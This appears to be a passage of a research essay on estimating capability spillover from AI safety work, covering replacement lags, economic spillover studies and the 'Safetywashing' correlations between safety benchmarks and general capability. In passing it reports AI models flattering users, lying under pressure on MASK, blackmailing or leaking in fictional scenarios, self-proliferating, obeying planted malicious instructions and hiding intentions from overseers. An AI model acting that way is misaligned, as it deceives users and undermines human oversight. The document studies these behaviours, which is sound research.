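| 3 per cent | 23 years | 54 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 6.6 years | 12 per cent |
| 75 per cent | 6 months | Practically zero |

A median lag of six months requires a far higher rate of rediscovery than these studies found. The speed of AI research makes up only part of the difference. If an AI project takes three months, a 2.5 per cent risk per project comes to nearly 10 per cent a year, and the median wait is still almost seven years.

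These waits are probably too long for AI. Scientists stop working on a discovery when they learn that someone else has made it, so the studies count only teams that finished at about the same time and miss those that would have finished two years later. The studies also count only the same discovery, but a different method that works equally well would end the replacement lag too. And the chance of discovery may rise over time, as it probably does in AI when cheaper compute lets more people afford the experiments.

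Bikard used another method, which treats two papers as a paired discovery if later authors keep citing them together in the same bracket. He found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The time between the two papers in a pair is an observed lag, but the sample is biased toward short lags because a paper that repeated a result ten years late would rarely receive equal credit. The method also ignores papers with fewer than five citations.

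Differences between ideas may matter more than the average. Hill and Stein estimated how many citations each protein was likely to bring, using only what scientists could know beforehand, and found that the promising proteins attracted many more teams. The most popular group drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy concludes that if one team misses an idea people can recognise as important, another will probably find it, but that ideas whose importance is clear only in retrospect may go undiscovered for a very long time. A safety technique with an unexpected capability benefit is the second kind of idea, which is the best reason to doubt that the six-month figure applies to all safety research.

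### Reproducing an unpublished advance

AI companies often announce what a system can do without publishing how they built it. The time a rival takes to match such a system is the most direct evidence from AI itself of how soon others would have made the same discovery. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it kept most of the method secret but disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason in a long chain of thought before answering. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, in January 2025, and it scored only three points below the full version of o1 on Epoch AI's index.

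Some products take much less time to reproduce. In February 2025 OpenAI launched Deep Research, a feature that searches the web and writes reports. Futurism reported that the AI company Hugging Face built an open-source rival in 24 hours. Deep Research ran on an existing model, so Hugging Face had to reproduce only the part that directed the searches.

Cases like these are better evidence for a minimum replacement lag than for the claim people use them to support, that everything in AI is replaceable. Without OpenAI's announcement, DeepSeek would not have known that the approach worked so well, or had o1's answers to study. An imitator can even train a model on the original's outputs. Counting from the release also understates the lag, because OpenAI had the method for some time before then. This suggests that the replacement lag for o1 was longer than four months. For Deep Research, the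 same reasoning gives a minimum of one day, which rules out almost nothing.

The minimum can fail in one situation, where a rival was close to an equally good method of its own but dropped it to copy the announced one. Dated internal records would help here, much as the protein database does in structural biology. For example, experiment logs from a laboratory that was already training models to reason before September 2024 would provide evidence of a short lag that release dates could not. A collection of cases would also need to include advances that rivals failed to reproduce, which rarely make the news.

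### Citations from capability papers

Another approach is to look for capability papers that cite safety papers. A citation shows that a capability researcher knew of the safety work, and the inference is that the work contributed something. The most developed version of this method comes from medicine. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) linked grants from the US National Institutes of Health to the articles they supported, and then to patents by private companies that cited those articles. Half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for. A similar study of safety research would have to follow citations into every area of AI, including those that seem unrelated to safety.

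Funders may favour areas where progress is about to happen anyway, so patents would follow the money even if the money achieved nothing. Citations alone cannot rule this out, so Azoulay and colleagues also used variation in funding that was unrelated to an area's promise. The institutes rank applications and fund them in order until the budget runs out. Whether an application near the cutoff gets funded is close to chance, so some research areas receive more money than expected. From this variation, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that an extra $10 million led to 2.7 more private patents. They counted patents in related areas whether or not they cited the funded work, so the estimate is net of any private research that public money displaced.

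In AI, citation counts overstate the influence of safety work when researchers cite papers out of courtesy or as background, and understate it when companies use methods without publishing anything. The understatement is probably larger at the frontier than elsewhere. Citations also don't measure the replacement lag. The time between a safety paper and the first capability paper that cites it shows how quickly people took up the idea, but other teams may have been about to publish the same method, even if it is heavily cited. Citation tracing is therefore most useful for choosing which safety papers to study more closely for their lag.

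### Economic estimates of research spillovers

Economists have spent decades estimating how one organisation's research affects others, but they measure the effects in money or patents rather than months. The main difficulty is that one company's research produces knowledge that another can use, but may also take away the other company's customers. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separates these effects by measuring how close companies are in technology and, independently, in the market. A company that uses similar technology but sells different products should gain from the research, while one that sells similar products using different technology should lose.

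Their basic measure of technological closeness compares the two companies' patents:

closeness = Σ(aₖ · bₖ) / √( Σaₖ² · Σbₖ² )

Here aₖ and bₖ are the shares of company A's and company B's patents that are in technology class k. The result is 1 if the companies have the same mix of patents and 0 if they have no class in common. If A divides its patents equally between two classes and all of B's are in one of them, their closeness is 0.71. Each $100 million of A's accumulated research therefore adds $71 million to the pool of knowledge available to B. A second pool uses shares of sales in each industry instead of patents. The economists estimate how a company's market value, productivity and patenting change with each pool. To test whether these relationships are causal, they use changes in federal and state tax incentives that made research cheaper for some companies than for others.

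Bloom and colleagues found that knowledge spillovers outweighed the business taken from rivals, and that the gross return to society was at least twice the return to the company that paid. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, extended the data to 2015 and to 1,985 companies, and estimated the return on additional research at 58 per cent for society and 14 per cent for the company. Safety research may likewise produce a safer product that wins customers from a rival without advancing the field, so a rise in one laboratory's revenue is poor evidence of capability spillover.

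*Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (Myers and Lanahan, 2022) examines grants from the US Department of Energy to small companies. Some states automatically added their own money to these grants, largely for reasons unrelated to project quality, so two technologies with the same federal funding could receive different totals almost by chance. Myers and Lanahan estimated that for every patent by a grant recipient, others produced three more. Their method compares the text of grant topics with the text of patents instead of relying on citations, so it can include companies that built on the research without acknowledging it.

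The result depends on how closely a patent must match the grant's topic. An earlier version, summarised in the National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5*, estimated 0.5 additional American patents with a strict match and 2.5 with a loose one. In that version, companies in other states reduced their work on the same technologies, so part of the new research replaced research that would have happened elsewhere. An estimate of capability spillover would miss this effect if it counted only the teams that built on a safety result.

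Either design would be hard to repeat with frontier AI laboratories. The early version of the energy study used 133,705 observations of more than 10,000 classes of technology, while only a few laboratories train the most capable models. Lucking and colleagues could separate knowledge from rivalry because the two pools were only moderately correlated, at 0.43. Frontier laboratories use similar methods to sell similar products, so their pools would rise and fall almost together. The laboratories also keep their best methods secret instead of patenting them, and no tax rule or funding cutoff changes their safety budgets at random. Funders of outside research could get closer to these designs by recording which proposals just passed or just missed their cutoff and following later capability work on the same topics. They would need many borderline proposals and learn little about research inside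 the companies.

### The lag for one country

The replacement lag for the whole world ends when anyone makes the discovery, but the lag for one country lasts until its own researchers make it or learn of it from abroad. Open publication makes the two almost equal, while secrecy or a breakdown in communication can separate them by years. Clancy reports that after the First World War began, citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent and scientists on the two sides increasingly worked on different topics. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years, and after the Soviet Union opened up he learned that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on such problems. A state deciding whether to share a safety technique with a rival therefore needs to estimate the rival's own lag, including the time it would take to copy the technique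 from published work or a released product. China's lag for reasoning models was at most about four months from o1's release, but the lag could be much longer for a method that leaves no trace in a product. Ordinary research also has spillovers abroad, and Myers and Lanahan found that 40 per cent of those from the American energy grants occurred outside the United States.

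## Correlating safety benchmark scores with general capability

Anyone can calculate the capabilities correlation from the scores of existing models, without guessing what other researchers would have discovered. It is a narrower measure than counterfactual acceleration, showing only whether a better score on a safety benchmark could come from greater capability alone, as in the example of anomaly detection.

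In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) calculated how strongly scores on dozens of safety benchmarks correlate with general capability. The title is their term for presenting a capability gain as progress in safety. For example, a company might train a larger model, see its score rise on a test of "truthfulness", and announce that the model is safer. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Readers tend to assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, researchers applying for safety grants have a reason to describe their work that way, and companies under public or regulatory pressure want to look responsible.

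### How to calculate it

The calculation starts with a table with one row per model and one column per capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues used 12 benchmarks, including GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MedQA (medical exam questions) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects).

The next step is to standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A score of 1 on any benchmark then means one standard deviation above the average model. Without this step, a benchmark with scores from 5 to 80 per cent would count for more than one with scores from 60 to 80 per cent.

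Principal component analysis then reduces each model's 12 numbers to one. With only two benchmarks, one could plot every model as a point on a sheet of paper. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the other, so the points would form a long cloud running from lower left to upper right. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest. With 12 benchmarks the plot has 12 dimensions, but the definition is the same. A model's capabilities score is its position along that direction:

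capabilities score of model i = Σⱼ wⱼ · zᵢⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the model's standardised score on benchmark j, and wⱼ is that benchmark's weight. The squares of the weights add up to 1. Benchmarks that correlate more strongly with the others get more weight. If all 12 benchmarks had the same weight, each weight would be about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5 overall.

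The chat models' scores ranged from −7.56, for the smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5, to 4.85, for Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B. Zero is the average of the models in the study, so a score is meaningful only relative to them. Larger models did not always score higher. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 1.10, slightly more than a Qwen 1.5 model with 72 billion.

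The last step is to compare the capabilities scores with the scores on a safety benchmark, reversed where necessary so that a higher score always means safer. Ren and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation, which looks only at the order of the models. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability, and the same models rank 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety. The two ranks differ by one place for four of the models and by nothing for the third. The squared differences, d², therefore add up to 4. For n models without ties, the correlation is

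ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n·(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6·4) / (5·24) = 0.8

In the paper's notation, this is 80 per cent. Identical rankings give 100 per cent, exactly opposite rankings give −100 per cent, and unrelated rankings give a value near zero.

Using ranks prevents one extreme model from dominating the result, but it ignores how far apart the scores are. A benchmark on which the best model beats the worst by a single point could still have a correlation of 100 per cent. Ren and colleagues therefore also consider the slope, which is how much the safety score rises as capability rises. A benchmark is well suited to safetywashing when both the correlation and the slope are high, since a company gains little from advertising a tiny improvement.

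They also repeat the calculation with training compute in place of the capabilities score, a useful check because it doesn't depend on their choice of capability benchmarks. Where developers haven't published the compute, they estimate it as 6 × parameters × training tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). For example, a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens would need about 8.4 × 10²² operations. They have compute figures for 21 of the 26 chat models.

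### The models and the yardsticks

The study covers 27 base models, which have had only pretraining, and 26 chat models, which have had further training to converse and follow instructions. All date from 2024 or earlier and belong to families with downloadable weights, such as Llama 2 and 3, Qwen 1.5 and Falcon. None is a reasoning model. OpenAI's GPT-4o appears only in a side comparison, where it is clearly ahead of the rest. The correlations therefore describe models that have since been far surpassed.

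The first principal component explained 70.8 per cent of the variance in benchmark scores among chat models and 78.3 per cent among base models, so a single number per model accounts for most of the differences between models across all 12 tests. If the benchmark scores were uncorrelated, the first component would explain roughly 20 per cent by chance in a sample this small.

The 70.8 per cent figure is almost another measure of how well the capability benchmarks agree. Among chat models, the average correlation between two of them was 67.5 per cent. If every pair among b benchmarks had the same correlation r, the first component would explain (1 + (b − 1)·r) / b of the variance, which is 70.2 per cent for b = 12 and r = 0.675.

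Ren and colleagues use the 67.5 per cent as a yardstick. If a safety benchmark tracks capability as closely as capability benchmarks track one another, it is hard to argue that the safety benchmark measures something else. As a comparison, they also cite the 81.5 per cent correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests designed to measure much the same thing. They treat correlations below 40 per cent as low, but this threshold is a convention rather than a result.

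A stricter comparison uses the 12 capability benchmarks' own correlations with the capabilities score, which is less noisy than any single test because it combines all 12. These correlations average 83 per cent, partly because each benchmark contributes to the score. The lowest is 61.5 per cent, for MATH, a set of competition problems. By this standard, a safety benchmark at 80 per cent looks like an ordinary capability benchmark, and one at 60 per cent looks like MATH, the least typical of the 12.

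### What the correlations were

These are the paper's main results for chat models, from the highest correlation to the lowest.

| Benchmark or metric | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (reversed) | Stated confidence close to the outcome | 95.5% (with MMLU accuracy) | Not given |
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
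| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation, as judged by a model | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that people prefer | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% | 34.2% |
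| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids social stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| RMS calibration error (reversed) | Stated confidence matches accuracy | 20.1% (with MMLU accuracy) | Not given |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful choices in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

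Many of the safety benchmarks that correlate highly with general capability are effectively exams. Researchers have used QuALITY and GPQA to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models that know more than their supervisors, but both benchmarks require a model to answer difficult questions correctly. Ren and colleagues conclude that both are capability benchmarks, and the version of their study published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, includes GPQA among the tests that make up the capabilities score.

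MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure alignment as giving people the answers they want. Their high correlations with general capability fit the worry about human feedback. *Frontier Lag* (2026) found a rank correlation of 92 per cent between Chatbot Arena ratings and the Epoch Capabilities Index across 53 models, compared with 62 per cent in the older study. The two studies used different models and capability scores, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean that people's preferences have changed.

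The biosecurity result follows almost entirely from how WMDP is scored. The benchmark consists of knowledge questions, and correct answers count against the model, so it is roughly an inverted capability benchmark. It is meant to test methods that remove or suppress dangerous knowledge. The sycophancy result is more informative because a model can know more without flattering its users more, yet among these models, the more capable ones flattered users more.

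Benchmarks with the same label can correlate with general capability in opposite directions. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one part in which the passage leaves the answer open, so a model may fall back on a stereotype, and another in which the passage supplies the answer. The correlation with capability is −37.3 per cent for the first part and 76.8 per cent for the second. BBQ's creators included the second part only as a contrast, but according to Ren and colleagues, developers including Google DeepMind have reported it as a safety result.

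Whether safety correlates with capability is therefore too broad a question. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues reached a similar view in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, using a larger sample of 192 models and eight safety benchmarks. To explain most of the differences between models, they needed three separate factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. A safety benchmark's name is also a less dependable guide to what it measures than a capability benchmark's name, since *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that safety benchmarks for the same concept agree with one another less than capability benchmarks do.

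The capabilities score also depends on which abilities it includes. In the conference version, Ren and colleagues built separate scores for mathematics, knowledge and common sense. TruthfulQA had a correlation of 86 per cent with the knowledge score but only 61 per cent with the mathematics score. The biosecurity test had correlations of −95 per cent with knowledge and −69 per cent with mathematics. Removing any one capability benchmark usually changed the overall scores little, although the scores of some models changed a great deal.

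The MACHIAVELLI result in the table needs particular caution because the two versions of the paper report it with opposite signs. The conference version uses 22 chat models and 24 base models, and most of its figures are close to those above: 80 per cent for ETHICS, 83 for TruthfulQA and −73 for sycophancy. For MACHIAVELLI, however, it gives between 46 and 55 per cent and concludes that power-seeking decreases as models become more capable, while the other version gives negative numbers of nearly the same size. It seems more likely that the two versions treat opposite ends of the scale as safe than that the models behaved differently. Until someone resolves this, MACHIAVELLI is poor evidence in either direction.

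### How one metric mixes calibration with accuracy

The two calibration metrics in the table are meant to measure the same property, but because their formulas differ, one correlates almost perfectly with accuracy and the other hardly at all.

For the confidence c that a model attaches to its chosen answer, the Brier score is the average squared difference between c and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Let p be the share of answers given with confidence c that turn out to be right. The score then splits into two parts:

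Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p·(1 − p)

The first part is the calibration error, and its square root is the RMS calibration error. The second part, which Ren and colleagues call the refinement term, does not contain c. It shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1, so a model can improve its Brier score by getting more answers right without becoming better calibrated.

Take two hypothetical models, each of which states the same confidence for every answer.

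| | Share of answers right | Stated confidence | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Model B | 90% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated. Model B assigns 100% confidence to every answer and is wrong one time in ten, but its Brier score is less than half of model A's. A developer that replaced A with B could report a large improvement in "calibration" even though the new model is overconfident.

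The Brier score is still a reasonable way to compare two calibration methods on the same model, as long as neither method changes the model's answers. When the score is used to compare different models, its refinement term can mislead. Ren and colleagues recommend the RMS calibration error for both purposes, but it also partly tracks capability. Its correlation with accuracy was 20.1 per cent on MMLU but 47.9 per cent on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, which is above the paper's threshold for a low correlation. The conference version describes the Brier score as getting slightly worse with capability, which contradicts the 95.5 per cent in the table, but the decomposition holds whichever is right.

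### Predicting the correlations by argument

Ren and colleagues conclude that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlate closely with general capability, and that nobody can reliably tell which half by reasoning alone. For most areas of safety research, they list plausible arguments on both sides and then compare them with the data.

Benchmarks for adversarial robustness, which test models on inputs designed to make them fail, vary widely in their correlation with general capability. ANLI, an older test of reasoning about text, has a correlation of 81.5 per cent, while three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals, have correlations between −28 and −43 per cent. For image models, the correlation is 97.9 per cent on one robustness test and −41.8 per cent on another. Two opposing arguments about robustness do not account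 for this variation. One is that robustness is separate from intelligence, because a person who became more resistant to poison would not become cleverer. The other is that greater capability will solve the problem, because a truly superintelligent system would not fall for simple tricks.

Some people expect smarter AI systems to be more moral, because more intelligent humans tend to be more cooperative. The result for ETHICS seems to support this expectation, but the result for sycophancy contradicts it.

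This is good evidence that such arguments are too coarse, but weaker evidence that people cannot predict correlations, because Ren and colleagues chose the arguments themselves and did not ask researchers to forecast the figures before seeing them. A simple rule would have predicted the table above fairly well: tests with a factually correct answer track capability, and tests of how a model tends to behave do not. Ren and colleagues suggest a similar rule for ethics, separating moral knowledge from "propensities", but they warn readers not to rely on the distinction without measuring.

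The warning is fair, because there are exceptions. Chatbot Arena rates behaviour, yet its scores have a 62.1 per cent correlation with general capability. The correlation is 57.8 per cent for IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit. For RuLES, another test of rule-following, it falls from 41.6 per cent in the basic version to 16.1 per cent when users try to talk the model out of the rules. If experts cannot do better than a rough rule of this kind, funders will have trouble screening proposals by argument alone.

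### The recommendations

Ren and colleagues mainly recommend that developers report the capabilities correlation of every new safety benchmark. This takes little extra work, since developers usually test many models on a new benchmark anyway and can look up or calculate those models' capability scores. Ren and colleagues also ask researchers to design benchmarks with low correlations, and ask companies not to claim that a model is safer unless they have made differential progress.

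This rests on Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard that safety research should achieve more than would have happened by default. By that standard, safety researchers should work on problems that will remain as models become more capable. The argument draws on "The Bitter Lesson", an essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton observes that methods that can exploit growing compute eventually overtake cleverer methods that cannot.

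The argument holds only if the benchmark measures the real problem and greater capability solves it soon enough. In the conference version, Ren and colleagues accept that greater capability will improve some highly correlated properties without fully achieving them. They also reject the idea that capability gains make AI safer overall, because the gains that make models more truthful also give them more knowledge useful for weapons.

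A low correlation with general capability does not show that a safety benchmark is good. A benchmark would also have a correlation near zero if it had too few questions to detect real differences between models, or if it measured something irrelevant. The correlation indicates whether a benchmark is distinct from capability, but its designers have to show separately that it measures safety.

Ren and colleagues would rather build the control for general capability into the metric itself. The RMS calibration error does this by leaving out the refinement term. Researchers could instead keep the benchmarks as they are and agree to compare safety methods only on the same underlying model, but Ren and colleagues doubt that such an agreement would last. Early research on image classifiers' robustness to corrupted pictures used metrics that adjusted for a model's general accuracy, but later work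 drifted back to metrics that did not.

The advice for safety techniques is the opposite of the advice for benchmarks. A good technique should raise the correlation between safety scores and capability, so that models become safer as they become more capable. The paper's results include a possible example. On a test of whether models refuse to help with cyberattacks, the correlation is −19.6 per cent among base models and 40.4 per cent among chat models. Training for conversation, which usually includes training to refuse harmful requests, seems to have turned capability from a slight disadvantage into an advantage on this test. A high correlation can therefore mean either that a benchmark never measured safety or that earlier safety work succeeded.

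### Later benchmarks that report a correlation

This practice began slightly before the recommendation. Ren and colleagues point out that RuLES and EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, had already reported how their scores related to capability. Some later benchmarks also report this relationship, although they don't all calculate it in the same way.

The closest successor, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), has the same lead author and aims to measure honesty separately from accuracy, which TruthfulQA fails to do. Each of its 1,500 examples gives a model a reason to state something false, for instance in a press statement. The researchers also ask the model about the same fact several times in neutral terms, to establish what it consistently answers without that reason. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the neutral answers. The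 accuracy score separately measures whether the neutral answers are true.

On MASK, accuracy had a rank correlation of 87.3 per cent with training compute across 27 models, while honesty had one of −59.9 per cent. The design clearly separates the two properties, but the honesty figure may overstate how much honesty declines with scale. MASK does not count a lie when a model's neutral answers are inconsistent, and smaller models are inconsistent more often, so they have fewer chances to be counted as lying. The comparison also uses only training compute, not a capabilities score.

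*PropensityBench* (2025) measures how prone AI agents are to unsafe behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation, in which a system spreads beyond its developers' control. It compares the results with each model's Elo score, a rating of overall quality, and reports a correlation of about 10 per cent. This is a Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves instead of ranks, so it is not strictly comparable with those in the table. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the best Elo scores but one of the worst safety results, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet also had a high Elo score and did much better on safety than most models rated above it.

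A published correlation can also go out of date. Larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA because they had picked up more human misconceptions, but still larger models later reversed the trend. The results for MASK may be shifting too. When *Lies We Can See* (2026) ran it on 12 newer models that process both images and text, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high on honesty. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), adding models was enough to reduce one safety metric's correlation with MMLU from 85 per cent across the first nine models to 16 per cent across twenty.

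## What a correlation across models says about research

The capabilities correlation describes how a safety score changes as models become more capable. Capability spillover is the change in capability caused by adding one piece of successful safety research. Neither can be worked out from the other, because the correlation compares finished models that differ in many ways at once.

A technique can improve a score that correlates strongly with capability across models without making a model more capable. Calibration is one example. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.955 (95.5 per cent in their notation) between accuracy and the Brier score. Suppose a model states 90 per cent confidence in every answer but is right only 60 per cent of the time. Its Brier score is (0.6 − 0.9)² + 0.6 · 0.4 = 0.33, where lower is better. Temperature scaling can correct this overconfidence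 by dividing the model's raw scores for the possible answers by a constant before converting them to probabilities. If this brings the stated confidence down to 60 per cent, the Brier score improves to 0.24. The model still picks the same answer to every question, because dividing by a constant doesn't change which answer scores highest, so its accuracy stays at 60 per cent.

Conversely, safety research could improve capabilities even when the correlation is low. The RMS calibration error, for example, had a correlation of only 0.201 with accuracy. A safety team might reduce this error with a method that lets a model judge how likely each of its answers is to be right. A developer could then have the model attempt a million mathematics problems that have no answer key, keep only the answers with at least 95 per cent confidence, and train a stronger model on them. This example is hypothetical,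 but reliable confidence would be useful wherever checked answers are scarce. The low correlation would have given a funder no reason to expect this spillover.

A more basic problem is that these correlations do not measure a technique's effect on capability. In the example above, applying temperature scaling to one model cuts its RMS calibration error from 0.30 to zero and also improves its Brier score. One of these scores has a correlation of 0.955 and the other 0.201, but the technique has only one effect on capability, so the two correlations cannot both measure it.

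Ren and colleagues mainly use the correlation to judge which safety problems will persist as models become more capable, and it is better suited to that purpose. But a funder who rejects a truthfulness project for fear of spillover needs evidence about the project's method, which the correlation doesn't provide.

### Does safety progress need capability progress?

A high correlation shows only that more capable models score better on certain tests. Researchers may have found the methods behind those scores on much weaker models, so the correlation does not show that safety researchers should help to advance capability. It also does not show that good safety research depends on frontier models, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both given as one reason for building them.

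A lot of safety research does use weak models. For example, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) studied how fine-tuning, or further training for a particular use, changes the safety of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. All the training ran on a single rented processor.

Some problems do require capable models. For example, nobody can fully test whether overseers would catch a model that hides its intentions until a model is able to hide them. Hendrycks and Mazeika think safety researchers should wait for the rest of the field to build such models. They also consider companies that believe they must stay ahead because their own motives are the purest. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that anyone can reliably sustain a large lead, and they think the same resources might reduce risk more if they went to safety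 research.

Much of this dispute is about timing. Suppose a safety team's capability work makes a model that is useful to study, and every later model, arrive three months earlier. Researchers then have no more time between the useful model and a dangerous one than they would have had anyway, and they lose three months of work on older models. That loss is small if they had little left to learn from the older models. Building the useful model sooner helps only if it speeds up the dangerous one by less, for instance because the team keeps its methods secret.

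Capability work may also displace safety work within a research area. Ren and colleagues say this has happened in scalable oversight. They say the term increasingly means giving models feedback on each step of their reasoning and making them better at mathematics.

### Confounding

A model released in 2024 usually had more training compute than one released in 2022, and often more safety training too, so safety and capability scores could rise together even if neither affected the other. The correlation could also change while the benchmark stayed the same. If developers began to remove dangerous biological knowledge from their best models, the strong negative correlation for the biosecurity test would weaken and might become positive.

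Base models have had no safety training after pretraining, so they offer a partial check on whether safety training produced the correlations. If it did, the correlations should mostly disappear among base models.

| Score, oriented so that higher is safer | Correlation among base models | Correlation among chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (with accuracy) | 0.986 | 0.955 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.697 | 0.812 |
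| MT-Bench | 0.642 | 0.787 |
| RMS calibration error (with accuracy) | 0.025 | 0.201 |
| Sycophancy | −0.656 | −0.668 |

The large correlations on these tests are nearly as strong among base models, so later safety training cannot be the main cause. This check is imperfect because newer base models also learn from newer text, which may include discussion of the tests.

Another check is to compare models from the same developer, which are more likely to have had similar safety training. *Safety, or Just Capability?* did this with 41 models from 12 developers, measuring capability by MMLU and GPQA scores. Among the six developers with at least four models each, the correlation between capability and safety was positive for some and negative for others. It averaged −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.26 for resisting jailbreaks.

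Which developer made a model mattered more than how capable the model was. After adjusting for capability, differences between developers accounted for about 34 per cent of the remaining variation in the models' ranks on the first test and 57 per cent on the second. This fits the idea that a company's choices about safety training affect these behaviours more than its models' general capability does. The evidence is only suggestive, because each developer contributed few models, and MMLU and GPQA may miss abilities that matter to an AI agent.

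### Negative correlations

Ren and colleagues see little risk of safetywashing in the biosecurity test, whose correlation with capability is −0.875. They are right in that a company cannot present a larger model as safer by citing a score that gets worse with size. But the test is hardly distinct from a measure of capability. The square of a rank correlation gives the share of variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. This share is 77 per cent for the biosecurity test, nearly the same as the 79 per cent for QuALITY, the reading test that Ren and colleagues classify as a capability benchmark. It is 4 per cent for the RMS calibration error.

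*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, by Desai and colleagues, ignores the sign of the correlation when it compares individual benchmarks. In a more detailed test based on answers to single questions, Desai and colleagues also built two statistical models for each pair of benchmarks. The first gave every AI model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the second gave it a separate ability for each. They then measured how much better the second statistical model predicted answers they had held back, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

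Assuming separate abilities for two capability benchmarks, instead of one shared ability, improved the prediction by only 0.012 on average. When a benchmark of unsafe behaviour was paired with a capability benchmark, the improvement was 0.016 after the researchers reversed the unsafe-behaviour scores. For two safety benchmarks with the same label, the average improvement was larger, at 0.032. The tests of unsafe behaviour therefore looked much like capability tests with the scores reversed.

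Treating a negative correlation as a low one can affect later research. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used the data from Ren and colleagues to pick nine benchmarks that it describes as immune to safetywashing. Using the correlation to choose benchmarks is sensible, but one of the nine is the sycophancy test, whose correlation with capabilities is −0.668. That is further from zero than Chatbot Arena's 0.621, and a developer could improve the sycophancy score just by using a weaker model.

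### How much depends on the sample

The correlation between two unrelated rankings varies around zero by chance, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of models. This is 0.41 for 7 models, 0.24 for 18 and 0.20 for 26, so a study of a few models can easily show a strong correlation between unrelated rankings.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* provides an example, using four benchmarks for AI agents and a main panel of up to 22 models from nine developers. In R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether the actions were unsafe. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in the material it reads.

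Across seven models, two kinds of safety seemed to trade off. Models that were better at recognising harmless records in R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about what chance would produce. The result for 18 models was also unstable, since removing one developer's models could move it anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39.

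That example compares two safety scores, but correlations with capability also changed. The correlation between MMLU and the recognition of harmless records fell from 0.85 to 0.16 as the panel grew from nine models to 20. If the two scores were unrelated, nine models would seldom produce a correlation of 0.85 by chance, so the first nine were probably an unusual group. The correlation between capability and the avoidance of blackmail and leaks was −0.44 with 21 models and −0.16 with 40. Among the added models, it was +0.54 for the first six and +0.01 for the next 13. The overall change could still be due to chance, since the 95 per cent interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78.

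Ren and colleagues tested more models than most of these small panels did, but their correlations are still imprecise. With 26 independent models, a standard approximation gives a range of about 0.60 to 0.92 for the TruthfulQA correlation of 0.812. Many of the 26 belong to the same few families, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The data still support the broad finding that TruthfulQA tracks capability, but a threshold of 0.40 cannot reliably separate a benchmark at 0.33 from one at 0.46.

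Correlations are more stable when the sample of models is larger. Desai and colleagues used 53 models from 31 families and calculated their uncertainty by resampling whole families, so that ten versions of one model would not count as ten independent results. They repeated the analysis for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after it, and their findings held in both groups. Correlations are therefore still worth using despite their instability, but each should be published with its list of models and an interval.

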